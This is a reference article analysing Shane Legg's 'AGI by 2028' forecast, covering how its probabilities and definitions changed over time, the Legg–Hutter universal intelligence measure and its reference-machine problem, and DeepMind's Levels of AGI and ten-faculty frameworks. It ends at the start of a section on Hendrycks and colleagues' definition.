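# Shane Legg's definitions of AGI and how to judge his 2028 forecast

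## What Legg predicted, with what probability and by what date

Shane Legg is a computer scientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He has been chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind since it was formed in 2023 by the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI whose abilities are as broad as a person's. People disagree about how good such a system has to be, and at what, and Legg has given more than one answer. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997. Legg came up with it independently in 2002 and popularised it with Ben Goertzel, his former boss.

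Legg is also known for a forecast he first made before co-founding DeepMind. People usually quote it as a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Although TIME reported in 2023 that he had not changed his mind about it, the event, the probability and the deadline have all changed at some point, so anyone judging the forecast has to know which version they mean.

### The record from 1999 to 2026

Legg has given two dates for the origin of the forecast. In a review of his predictions at the end of 2010, he traced it to 1999. In October 2023, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*), he said he formed the belief around 2001, while working as a software engineer, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

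Legg took from Kurzweil the claims that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. If they did, algorithms that could use more computation and data would keep becoming more valuable, so researchers would have a strong incentive to look for them. Legg expected a feedback loop, in which better algorithms make data and computation more valuable and so attract investment in more of both. Extrapolating these trends, he estimated that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and he expected this to start making AGI possible. By 2023 he thought that first step had happened.

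The earliest version of the forecast with a full set of figures is in Legg's blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), published that December. Legg wrote that for ten years he had simply predicted "roughly human level AGI" in 2025, and that he was now trying to be more precise. His single most likely year was still about 2025, his expected value was 2028, and his 90% "credibility region" ran from 2018 to 2036. The blogger Al Fin (2009) repeated these figures in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* the same month, so they are not a later reconstruction. Legg's account of first predicting simply 2025 is hard to reconcile with the one in TIME, which gives "50% by 2028" as his original prediction, made more than two decades before the article.

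By 2009 his reasons had also changed somewhat. He expected the fastest supercomputers to pass 10^20 operations a second before 2030 and concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle. The open question was algorithms, which he approached through neuroscience, a field he had spent the year learning. The brain seemed to him a sensible design for an AGI, and researchers already partly understood its system for reinforcement learning (learning from reward). He considered the cortex the hard part and did not expect neuroscientists to explain it soon, but he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models able to fill its role.

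Carl Shulman immediately questioned the width of the 90% region in the comments, asking how Legg could be so confident when people of similar ability and knowledge disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed all three of theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computing power, and that those he had asked gave similar estimates. He conceded that they were quite likely a biased sample. When Shulman named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as a well-qualified dissenter, Legg said he hoped Tenenbaum was right but doubted that cognitive science had much to offer AGI.

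Legg made two further statements in 2011, and they do not match. An interviewer for the blogging site LessWrong asked him by what year he would put the chance of "human-level machine intelligence" at 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. He answered 2018, 2028 and 2050, which is the source of the familiar "50% by 2028". In the same interview he called "human level" a rather vague term, since a machine would surely be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. Then, on 31 December 2011, he wrote on his blog that his prediction for human-level AGI was still a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, barring something like a nuclear war.

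Most of the field ignored this for years. In *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (2022), Legg recalled that researchers would roll their eyes at AGI and walk away. By the time Patel interviewed him, two of the best-known sceptics of his timeline, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had moved to estimates of five to twenty years. Legg told Patel that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 but would not be surprised if it took longer, because research often runs into unexpected problems. By AGI he now meant a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. A secondary list, *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, attributes to him a 2023 estimate of an 80% chance before 2037.

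In December 2025, Legg gave the 50% to "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He thought it was roughly two years away, and that "full AGI", covering the whole range of human cognition, would follow three to six years later. The new name did not lower the bar much, if at all, since the description he gave Patel in 2023 is nearly the same. It is harder to say whether "roughly human level" meant the same thing in 2009.

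In September 2026 Legg told the *Financial Times* that he still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. He also rejected other industry leaders' claims that AGI had already arrived, according to a Chinese summary of the interview, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Ten weeks later, on 25 November 2026, he put the chance of arrival "before 2028" first at over 50% and then at 65%. He added that he was about to consult someone who tracks the key metrics, so the 65% may be provisional.

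### What the published figures imply

Legg's numbers from 2009 and 2011 mix three kinds of average. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the year with half the probability on either side, so it is the only one that corresponds to "a 50% chance by" a given year. The mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by probability. The three coincide in a symmetrical bell curve but differ in a log-normal distribution, which describes quantities whose logarithm follows a bell curve. A log-normal curve starts at zero, rises quickly to its peak and then falls away in a long tail to the right. The tail makes the mean later than the median, and the median later than the mode. Legg noticed this effect in 2009, when the probability he gave to the 2030s pushed his expected date to 2028.

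So a mean of 2028 is not a 50% chance by 2028. The arithmetic that follows is this reference's own calculation from the parameters Legg published. Let the clock start at the beginning of 2010, so that the mode lies 15 years out and the mean 18. For a log-normal with parameters μ and σ,

mode = e^(μ − σ²), median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2).

Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(1.5σ²) = 18/15 = 1.2, so σ is about 0.35. The median is then 16.9 years, which falls at the end of 2026. On this curve, Legg gave AGI a 57% chance of arriving before 2028 and a 63% chance by the end of that year. The shortest interval containing 90% of the probability runs from about 2018 to 2037, close to the 2018 to 2036 he stated, which suggests that the reconstruction is about right.

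The percentiles from the LessWrong interview describe a wider distribution than the 2009 curve. A log-normal curve starting in late 2009 can pass through all three exactly, but its σ is 0.62, its mode is near 2022 and its mean is near 2032. In practice, the two curves differ in the tail, where the 2009 curve reaches 90% in about 2036 and Legg's interview figures reach it only in 2050. He published both sets of figures in 2011 and called the narrower one unchanged. The secondary list attributes to him a 2023 forecast of 80% before 2037, which falls between the two. Given no AGI by 2023, the narrow curve would have implied 87% before 2037 and the wide one 61%.

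The passage of time matters more than the choice of curve. A forecaster who gives AGI some chance of arriving in each year, and then watches the years go by without it, has to remove the probability that sat on those years and spread it over the ones that remain. If F(t) is the probability of arrival by time t, then the chance of arrival before a deadline D, given that nothing has arrived by now, is

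[F(D) − F(now)] / [1 − F(now)].

On the 2009 curve, F(now) is 0.499 at the end of November 2026, and F at the start of 2028 is 0.569. The remaining chance of arrival before 2028 is 0.071/0.501, or 14%, and the chance by the end of 2028 is 26%. The same calculation for the dates of Legg's other statements gives the following results.

| Date | Legg's stated chance | 2009 curve, before 2028 | 2009 curve, by end of 2028 |
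|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2009 | mode 2025, mean 2028 | 57% | 63% |
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | 40% | 49% |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028 | 24% | 35% |
| September 2026 | 50% by 2028 | 16% | 28% |
| End of November 2026 | 65% before 2028 | 14% | 26% |

These figures do not depend much on the exact dates used. Counting from 2012, or taking "2025" and "2028" to mean the middle of those years, changes the last row by little more than a percentage point. The wider curve from the interview gives even lower figures, about 7% and 14%.

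In October 2023, Legg could repeat "50% by 2028" almost without revising his forecast, provided he meant the end of the year. By September 2026, nearly three more years had passed without AGI, so holding the number at 50% meant he had become much more optimistic about the time left. The move to 65% is larger than it looks for the same reason. The old curve leaves a 14% chance, and going from 14% to 65% multiplies the odds by about eleven.

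Legg's 65% may still be reasonable. The percentages in the table are adjusted only for the fact that AGI had not arrived, and not for anything else learned about AI since 2009. Legg has watched the field's progress from inside a leading laboratory, and that progress may well justify an elevenfold increase in the odds. But it has to be the evidence for the 65%. The forecast's age doesn't support it, because with only the table's adjustment, the 2009 forecast would have fallen to 14% by now.

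### When the deadline falls

"By 2028" can mean before 1 January 2028 or by 31 December 2028. On the 2009 curve, the later deadline raises the probability by twelve percentage points.

Legg has not said explicitly whether his forecast includes 2028 itself, and his two clearest remarks conflict. In 2023 he joked to Patel that in 2029 someone would tell him he had been wrong, and that he would have to remind them he had only said 50%. The joke makes sense only if the forecast is still open during 2028. But his wording in November 2026 was "before 2028", which fairly clearly excludes that year. His statements between the two are less clear. In December 2025 "roughly two years" pointed to the end of 2027 but could easily include 2028, and in September 2026 he went back to "by 2028".

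The two clear versions of Legg's forecast should have separate deadlines. The 50% forecast he made in 2023 runs to 31 December 2028, and the 65% forecast he made in 2026 runs to 31 December 2027. If a system first met the standard in June 2028, the 2023 forecast would have come true and the 2026 forecast would have failed. His 2011 versions were also conditional on no war or catastrophe interrupting progress, which he has not always repeated since.

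### What one outcome can show about a probability

Even if the event and the deadline are clearly defined, a 50% forecast cannot turn out right or wrong as a plain prediction can. Forecasters usually grade probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by the deadline. At 65%, Legg scores 0.12 if AGI arrives in time and 0.42 if it does not.

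One outcome is weak evidence about whether 65% was a good estimate. If the true chance were exactly 65%, a forecaster who said 65% would have an expected Brier score of 0.23, against 0.25 for one who said 50% (lower is better). It would take many forecasts of the same kind to tell the two forecasters apart. A single outcome is more informative when forecasters disagree strongly. Someone who said 10% would score 0.81 if AGI arrived and 0.01 if it did not, and its arrival would favour Legg's 65% over that 10% by a factor of 6.5.

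### The proto-AGI forecast of 2011

Legg has made one related forecast whose deadline has already passed. In the post of 31 December 2011, he added that he expected to see an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. He expected it to have basic vision, basic sound processing, basic movement control and basic language abilities, essentially all learnt rather than programmed in advance. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

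When the eight years were up, readers on LessWrong disagreed about how to score the forecast. One thought that rudimentary learned versions of each ability existed by then, but in separate systems, and that as far as he knew nobody had tried to combine them. Others later pointed to Gato, a single model that DeepMind published in 2022. One of them thought Gato confirmed the forecast, about three years late. Another argued that a serious effort could have produced something good enough in 2019, but that nobody had tried very hard.

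Legg wrote of "a system", so a collection of separate programs does not satisfy the forecast, and what a determined team could have built is a different question from the one he answered. As he worded it, the forecast did not come true by its date. Gato may have fulfilled it later, but that is less certain than supporters of this view assumed. Patel described Gato to Legg as one model that could take in images, video games and even actions. That covers vision and control, but Legg's list also included basic sound processing, which neither Patel's description nor the LessWrong exchange covers.

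## Judging the forecast by the 2007 universal intelligence measure

Two years before his 2009 forecast, Legg published a mathematical definition of intelligence with Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist then at the Australian National University. If that definition gave a number for human-level intelligence, anyone could judge the forecast by measuring an AI system against that number. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) surveys definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condenses them into one: intelligence is how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, so they turned each part of that phrase into mathematics.

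### From the phrase to a formula

The agent is whatever is under test, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and it receives a reward when it is right. The best policy with fair coins is to guess one head every time, but if the coins are biased, a good agent learns from past tosses and changes its guess. Formally, an agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far, and an environment μ is a similar rule for observations and rewards.

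Legg and Hutter then needed a single number for an agent's success in one environment. A simple sum of rewards could grow without limit. Discounting later rewards would fix that, but someone would have to choose the discount rate. So they admitted only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1. The agent's value V in an environment is its expected total reward:

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1.

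Legg and Hutter took the "wide range" to be every computable environment, meaning every one whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. There are infinitely many of these environments, which cannot all carry the same weight, so they gave more to the simpler ones. This follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. IQ tests reward the same preference. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits those four numbers and continues with 58.

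Their gauge of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long random string has high complexity, because there is usually no program much shorter than the string itself. The programs have to run on some particular computer, and Legg and Hutter call this the reference machine. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, and the agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum:

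Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

The score lies between 0 and 1 and rewards breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it plays chess superbly but does badly at nearly everything else. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher.

### Why nobody can compute the score

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI starts by assigning every computable environment the same weight, 2^(−K), that it has in the formula. It revises these probabilities after each observation and then takes the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. Another agent may do better in a particular environment, but none can do better on the weighted total, because AIXI maximises that total.

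AIXI cannot be built, and nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable. Establishing K for an environment requires proof that no shorter program produces it. Some shorter programs run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. A search can find a short program, which gives an upper limit on K, but there is no general way to prove that the program is the shortest.

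Legg and Hutter accepted this. They were defining a concept, and they thought practical tests could approximate it later. They compared it to randomness, which mathematicians can define through Kolmogorov complexity even though they can only check a sequence for a limited number of patterns.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem for judging the forecast. Suppose there are only two environments, A with a complexity of 2 bits and B with a complexity of 4 bits, so their weights are 2^(−2) = 0.25 and 2^(−4) = 0.0625. Agent X does well in A and badly in B, and agent Y does the opposite. On a second reference machine, the complexities and therefore the weights are swapped, which can reverse the ranking of X and Y.

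| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score if A is simpler | Score if B is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.231 | 0.081 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.131 | 0.244 |

X is the more intelligent agent on the first machine and Y on the second, although neither has changed its behaviour.

Changing the machine can shift the weights only by a limited amount. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter, so K changes by no more than the length of the interpreter. But the shift can still be large, because K is in the exponent of the weight. A 2-bit interpreter can change a weight by a factor of 4, which was enough to reverse the ranking above, and a 100-bit interpreter can change it by a factor of about 10^30.

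Legg and Hutter acknowledged that agents' relative intelligence could change with the machine. They suggested using only simple machines and expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

### The 2011 attempt to run the test

Legg tried to find out how much the choice matters in practice. He presented an early version of a test at the Singularity Summit in 2010. Bayesian Investor's *quantifying artificial intelligence* (2010), a blog post by someone who heard the talk, describes the test as running on more than a thousand environments. Legg and Veness (2011) give the full account in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and call the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

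They avoided calculating K by generating programs at random, bit by bit, and using each one as an environment. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being generated, so a plain average of the agent's results already favours simple environments. They chose BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, as the reference machine and added an instruction for randomness. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn. They ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

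Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent. One acted at random, and another, Freq, tracked the average reward for each action and ignored its observations. Three were versions of Q-learning, a standard method of learning from reward, and the sixth was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents finished in the order the researchers expected, with the random agent last and MC-AIXI first. MC-AIXI learned slowly and did not come first in shorter trials. When Legg and Veness gave it more computation for planning, its score rose consistently.

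The ranking stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols, swapped the order of observation and reward, or raised the limit on computation. This is mildly encouraging, but these are all small changes to one machine. They tested no people, described their work as a single data point, and called the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the "most worrying potential problem" with the measure.

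### How bad the distortion can get

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that on some reference machines AIXI scores almost zero while other agents score almost 1. They also proved that, with a suitable choice of reference machine, any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes.

One of the proofs uses an environment in which the first action AIXI would choose leads to zero reward for ever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. A reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the weight and share the remaining 0.1% among all the others. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. This weighting still meets the formal requirements, because every computable environment keeps some weight. Leike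 and Hutter concluded that the score is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter was one of the two people who had proposed it.

Leike and Hutter agreed that their machines were unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, which makes it hard to rule theirs out on the grounds that nobody would choose them. They discuss the work of Markus Müller, who looked for a stable ranking of machines based on how easily they imitate one another and proved that none exists. Another idea is to agree on a standard machine and allow only machines that can imitate it, and be imitated by it, using a short interpreter. Someone would have to choose the standard, and the rule might not exclude much. In one of Leike and Hutter's constructions, a distorted machine can imitate an ordinary one with an interpreter of about ten bits.

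Prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of machine. A predictor sees what happens next whether or not it guessed correctly, so it can recover from bad starting assumptions, whereas an agent that never tries an action may never learn what reward it would have received. Still, a poor choice of machine can greatly weaken a predictor's guarantees. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that these guarantees keep their form on a new machine, but their constants can grow exponentially with the length of the interpreter.

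### Repairs proposed in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work improves the agent without changing how it is scored. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI can fail to converge on the best behaviour if its starting assumptions are bad, and that extra exploration eases the problem. A more exploratory agent may well learn more, but its score still depends on how the reference machine weights the environments.

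Another option is to choose the reference machine by convention. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) treats the machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people converge on because they expect others to do the same. With a shared machine, everyone would at least calculate the same score. But the convention would come too late for Legg's forecast, because nobody agreed on a machine in 2009 and anyone proposing one now already knows what current AI systems are good at.

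Averaging over many machines does not remove the choice either, because someone still has to decide how much weight each machine gets. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a predictor that mixes all possible machines belongs to the same class as one built on a single machine.

The most concrete repair bases the reference machine on human culture. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) revised the C-test, an older test related to the universal measure, in which the examinee continues a sequence. He used a language model as the reference machine and prompts as its programs. A prompt counts as simple if the model assigns it a high probability, given the sequence so far, and needs little computation to carry it out. One of his sequences begins with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia, and the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". This rule is a short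 program for a language model, but a bare Turing machine has no built-in geography, so its program would have to include the whole list.

Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models. The models succeeded less often on harder items, with difficulty measured in bits (a rank correlation of −0.79), and their scores agreed fairly well with an independent index of AI capability (0.76). This is good evidence that a culturally loaded reference machine can produce a useful scale. But the test has no human pass mark, and it only covers sequences. Legg and Hutter had criticised the original C-test for leaving out action and exploration.

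Some critics reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions across many environments but does not accept Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. If that objection is right, even a perfect choice of reference machine would not fix the measure.

### Can the measure score the forecast?

The universal measure can't settle whether Legg's forecast is right, because it is a continuous scale with no point marked "human", and Legg never seems to have added one. His personal website covered both the measure and the forecast. It hosted a copy of Legg and Hutter's paper, and an online discussion, *AIXI-style IQ tests*, links to a post about AIQ that he published there in November 2011, a few weeks before he restated the forecast. Yet in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he predicts "roughly human level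 AGI" without mentioning the measure, and he gave no score when he restated the forecast in 2010 and 2011.

A judge could try to supply the missing threshold by testing people, but in the toy example the result would depend on the choice of machine. If Y is a typical person and X is an AI system, the AI scores well above the person on the first machine but only about a third as high as the person on the second.

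The threshold could also be far too low. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. Legg and Veness cite an experiment with a different test, set in small artificial environments, in which people did no better than simple Q-learning. They thought the random patterns in those environments suited algorithms better than people. If people also did no better than Q-learning on the universal measure, that algorithm, which dates from 1989, would count as human-level, and AGI would already have existed when Legg published his forecast in 2009.

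Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts without training. It is therefore fair to compare it with a language model's architecture and training method. But people who ask whether AGI has arrived usually have a finished, trained model in mind, so it is unclear which of the two the judge should test.

Legg and Hutter co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* with others, and they no longer use the measure to decide what counts as AGI. *From AGI to ASI* describes its use of the score as "not literal". It uses the score as a continuum that runs up to AIXI, and defines AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks.

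### Why Legg turned to a human standard

Legg explained the change to Patel in 2023. He still thought the 2007 work had clarified the nature of intelligence as the ability to perform well across many domains. But the theory could not determine which reference machine to use, and the measure was not computable. Since someone had to choose the machine, he thought the most natural choice was one that emphasises the kinds of environment people live in. Human intelligence is familiar and certainly possible, and it has changed the world. Matching it would also matter economically, philosophically and historically.

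In 2011, Legg and Veness had already suggested that a complex reference machine should closely resemble the real world, so that each challenge would come up about as often in the test as in life. They used BF instead because a realistic machine would be much harder to develop.

Legg's later definitions resemble the measure in that they are also about performance over a broad range of tasks, and the human standard can be seen as an informal way to weight those tasks. But choosing a reference machine sets only the weights, not how high a score is enough, and Legg took that threshold from human performance as well. He also changed the scoring rule. In a weighted sum, a high score in one environment can make up for failure in another, which is how X beat Y on the first machine while earning only 0.1 in B. Legg told Patel that an AGI must not have gaps of that kind. In that respect the human standard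 replaces the measure, even if Legg reached it by thinking about the measure's weakest point.

The change gives up one of the main attractions of the original measure, which was that it did not depend on human intelligence. In 2007 Legg and Hutter described universal intelligence as "in no way anthropocentric". They objected to the Turing test partly because it tests for humanness. They also criticised a proposal to call a machine intelligent if it excelled at every established test of human intelligence, because a bundle of special-purpose programs might pass and be nearly useless at anything else. The same objection applies to Legg's later approach.

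A human standard can also change over time. Genewein and colleagues note that people become more capable as education and technology improve, so they measure AGI against the median individual today. Legg's 2009 phrase, "roughly human level", did not specify which people he meant or what tools they could use.

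## Judging the forecast by the 2023 Levels of AGI

In November 2023, a month after Legg repeated his forecast to Patel, he and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind published a graded scale for AI systems in *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). They began by comparing nine existing ideas of AGI, including Legg's own, which is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. They pointed out that his definition leaves unclear which tasks and which people he means.

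From the comparison they drew six principles for any definition of AGI:

1. It should concern what a system can do, not how the system does it. An AGI needs neither consciousness nor human-like thinking.
2. It should cover both generality (how many kinds of task a system can handle) and performance (how well it handles them).
3. It should include metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical abilities make a system more general, but an AGI does not need them.
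4. Showing that a system can do the tasks is enough. Nobody has to deploy it.
5. The test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even if those are harder to score.
6. It should mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

Under these principles, a lack of capable robots would not count against Legg's forecast. An unreleased model could also fulfil it, provided its laboratory demonstrated what the model can do.

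### The grid and its thresholds

The scale is a grid, with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. Narrow systems do one task or a defined set of tasks, and general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
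| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the median of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
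| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet |

From Level 2 upwards, the comparison group for each task is adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level by meeting that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, and may do much better on some.

The ratings are the researchers' own estimates from September 2023. They judged the language models of the time to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated the models Emerging AGI overall. A September 2025 revision of the paper renamed Level 4, originally "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 ratings.

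### Choosing a rung

On this scale, the word "AGI" appears in the name of every general level from Emerging to Exceptional, and no single level marks the point at which AGI is achieved. Anyone who uses the scale to score Legg's forecast therefore has to choose which level counts as AGI.

Legg can't have meant Emerging AGI in his forecast, because by that standard it had already come true by 2023. "Levels of AGI", which he co-wrote, placed ChatGPT at that level as of September 2023, and in October he still gave AGI only a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

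Competent AGI is the strongest candidate for the level to use in judging Legg's forecast. Morris and colleagues say it is probably the best match for many earlier definitions of AGI, and they list Legg's among them. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues also equated their median-person definition of AGI with Competent AGI, but they left out the word "skilled", and that omission can make the standard much lower.

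Suppose 1,000 adults check a small company's accounts for errors, and 100 of them are trained bookkeepers. The 900 untrained adults all score below 50 out of 100, mostly around 20. The bookkeepers have a median score of 70, and 15 of them score below 50. An AI system that scores 50 beats 915 of the 1,000 adults. It is far above the median adult, so it easily passes this task under the 2026 wording. Under the 2023 wording it is still Emerging, because it beats only 15% of the people who know how to do the task.

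Comparing a system with skilled adults rather than all adults sets a much higher standard for specialised work, where most adults are unskilled, but hardly changes the standard for tasks that nearly every adult can do, such as following the plot of a film. A system that reaches the median of skilled adults on most tasks would satisfy both wordings, so a judge could call the forecast fulfilled without choosing between them. If a system beats only the median adult, the verdict depends on which wording the judge follows.

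Expert AGI goes beyond "roughly human level", the phrase Legg used in 2009. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and full superintelligence, for which they set a much higher standard.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Legg co-wrote, set out in April 2025 how Google DeepMind planned to prevent severe harm from AGI. Shah and colleagues chose to prepare for a higher level, Exceptional AGI, at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and they thought it plausible that developers would build powerful AI systems by 2030. Their choice doesn't change the standard for Legg's forecast, because a safety plan has to cover systems more capable than the first AGI, and they say that they are taking a precautionary approach.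 A 50% chance of Exceptional AGI by 2028 would be a much bolder forecast than the one Legg has been repeating.

### What the scale leaves open

Choosing Competent AGI still doesn't give a judge a test, because Morris and colleagues do not specify the tasks and are vague about how many a system must pass. In one place they require the threshold performance on "most" tasks, but elsewhere they expect the share to be very high, though probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being consistently good at everything. A system that passed 70% of the tasks would fit the first description but not the second.

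"Levels of AGI" partly settles whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A system has to reach the threshold on each task separately for that task to count, so excelling at chess cannot raise its result in essay writing. In Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, excelling at chess could raise the total score. But a system may fail some tasks completely, and "Levels of AGI" does not specify whether any particular task is compulsory.

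This gap is serious for learning. Morris and colleagues consider the ability to learn new skills essential because no developer can prepare a system for every possible use. Yet they do not say how much practice a system may have, how well it must perform afterward, or how long it must retain the skill. If learning is only one item among hundreds, a system could fail it and still count as Competent.

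"Levels of AGI" also leaves open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. A bookkeeper with a good AI assistant will probably find more errors than one without, so allowing such tools would raise the standard as AI improves.

Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark because they thought the work was immensely complex and needed people from many organisations and disciplines. They also thought that psychologists' tests for people might not measure the same abilities in a machine. Nobody can list everything a general system might do, so they wanted a "living benchmark", with an agreed way of adding new tasks. They thought it would be simpler to show that a system is not an AGI, by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. Legg's later two-stage test uses the same idea. This is sensible advice for a research field, but judging Legg's forecast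 requires a test to be ready before his deadline.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a plan for such a test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. Legg is the last of the paper's thirteen authors, who also include Morris.

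The method has three stages. First, evaluators give the system a range of tasks for each faculty, ideally with private questions that it can't have seen in training. An independent party checks the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of those people that the system outperforms on each faculty, and these percentages form its cognitive profile.

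The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a U.S. high-school diploma. This group is broader than the skilled adults in the 2023 paper. Most people with a high-school diploma are not bookkeepers, so the AI system in the example above would also pass when compared with this group.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, so strengths do not offset weaknesses. They do not label any profile as AGI, but the natural pass mark would be the human median on all ten faculties.

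This test is stricter than it sounds. Suppose people's scores on each faculty follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. The chance that a person is above the median on all n faculties is then 1/(n + 1), or one in eleven for ten faculties. The other ten in eleven would fail the test, although nobody would deny that they have general intelligence. A system that passes would therefore have more even abilities than most people.

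The framework is more specific about learning than the 2023 scale, and includes learning from rewards, from watching others and through practice. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from what is in their context (the text and other input the systems are working with). The researchers think a robust system should be able to retain new skills over time.

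The tests are largely missing. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in coverage for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and concluded that existing benchmarks could not reliably measure a system's abilities. Their profiles are of hypothetical systems. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition platform, to build the missing evaluations.

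Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a profile of any real system since then. On 24 November 2026 it launched another benchmark, with 544 prompts that test whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Such reliability matters for AGI, but the benchmark does not produce a profile across the ten faculties. So far, the framework has not produced a result by which to judge Legg's forecast. If Google DeepMind completes the framework, a result would carry some of Legg's own authority.

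### The well-educated adult

A second group already has a scoring system and has used it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and the AI critic Gary Marcus, but not Legg.

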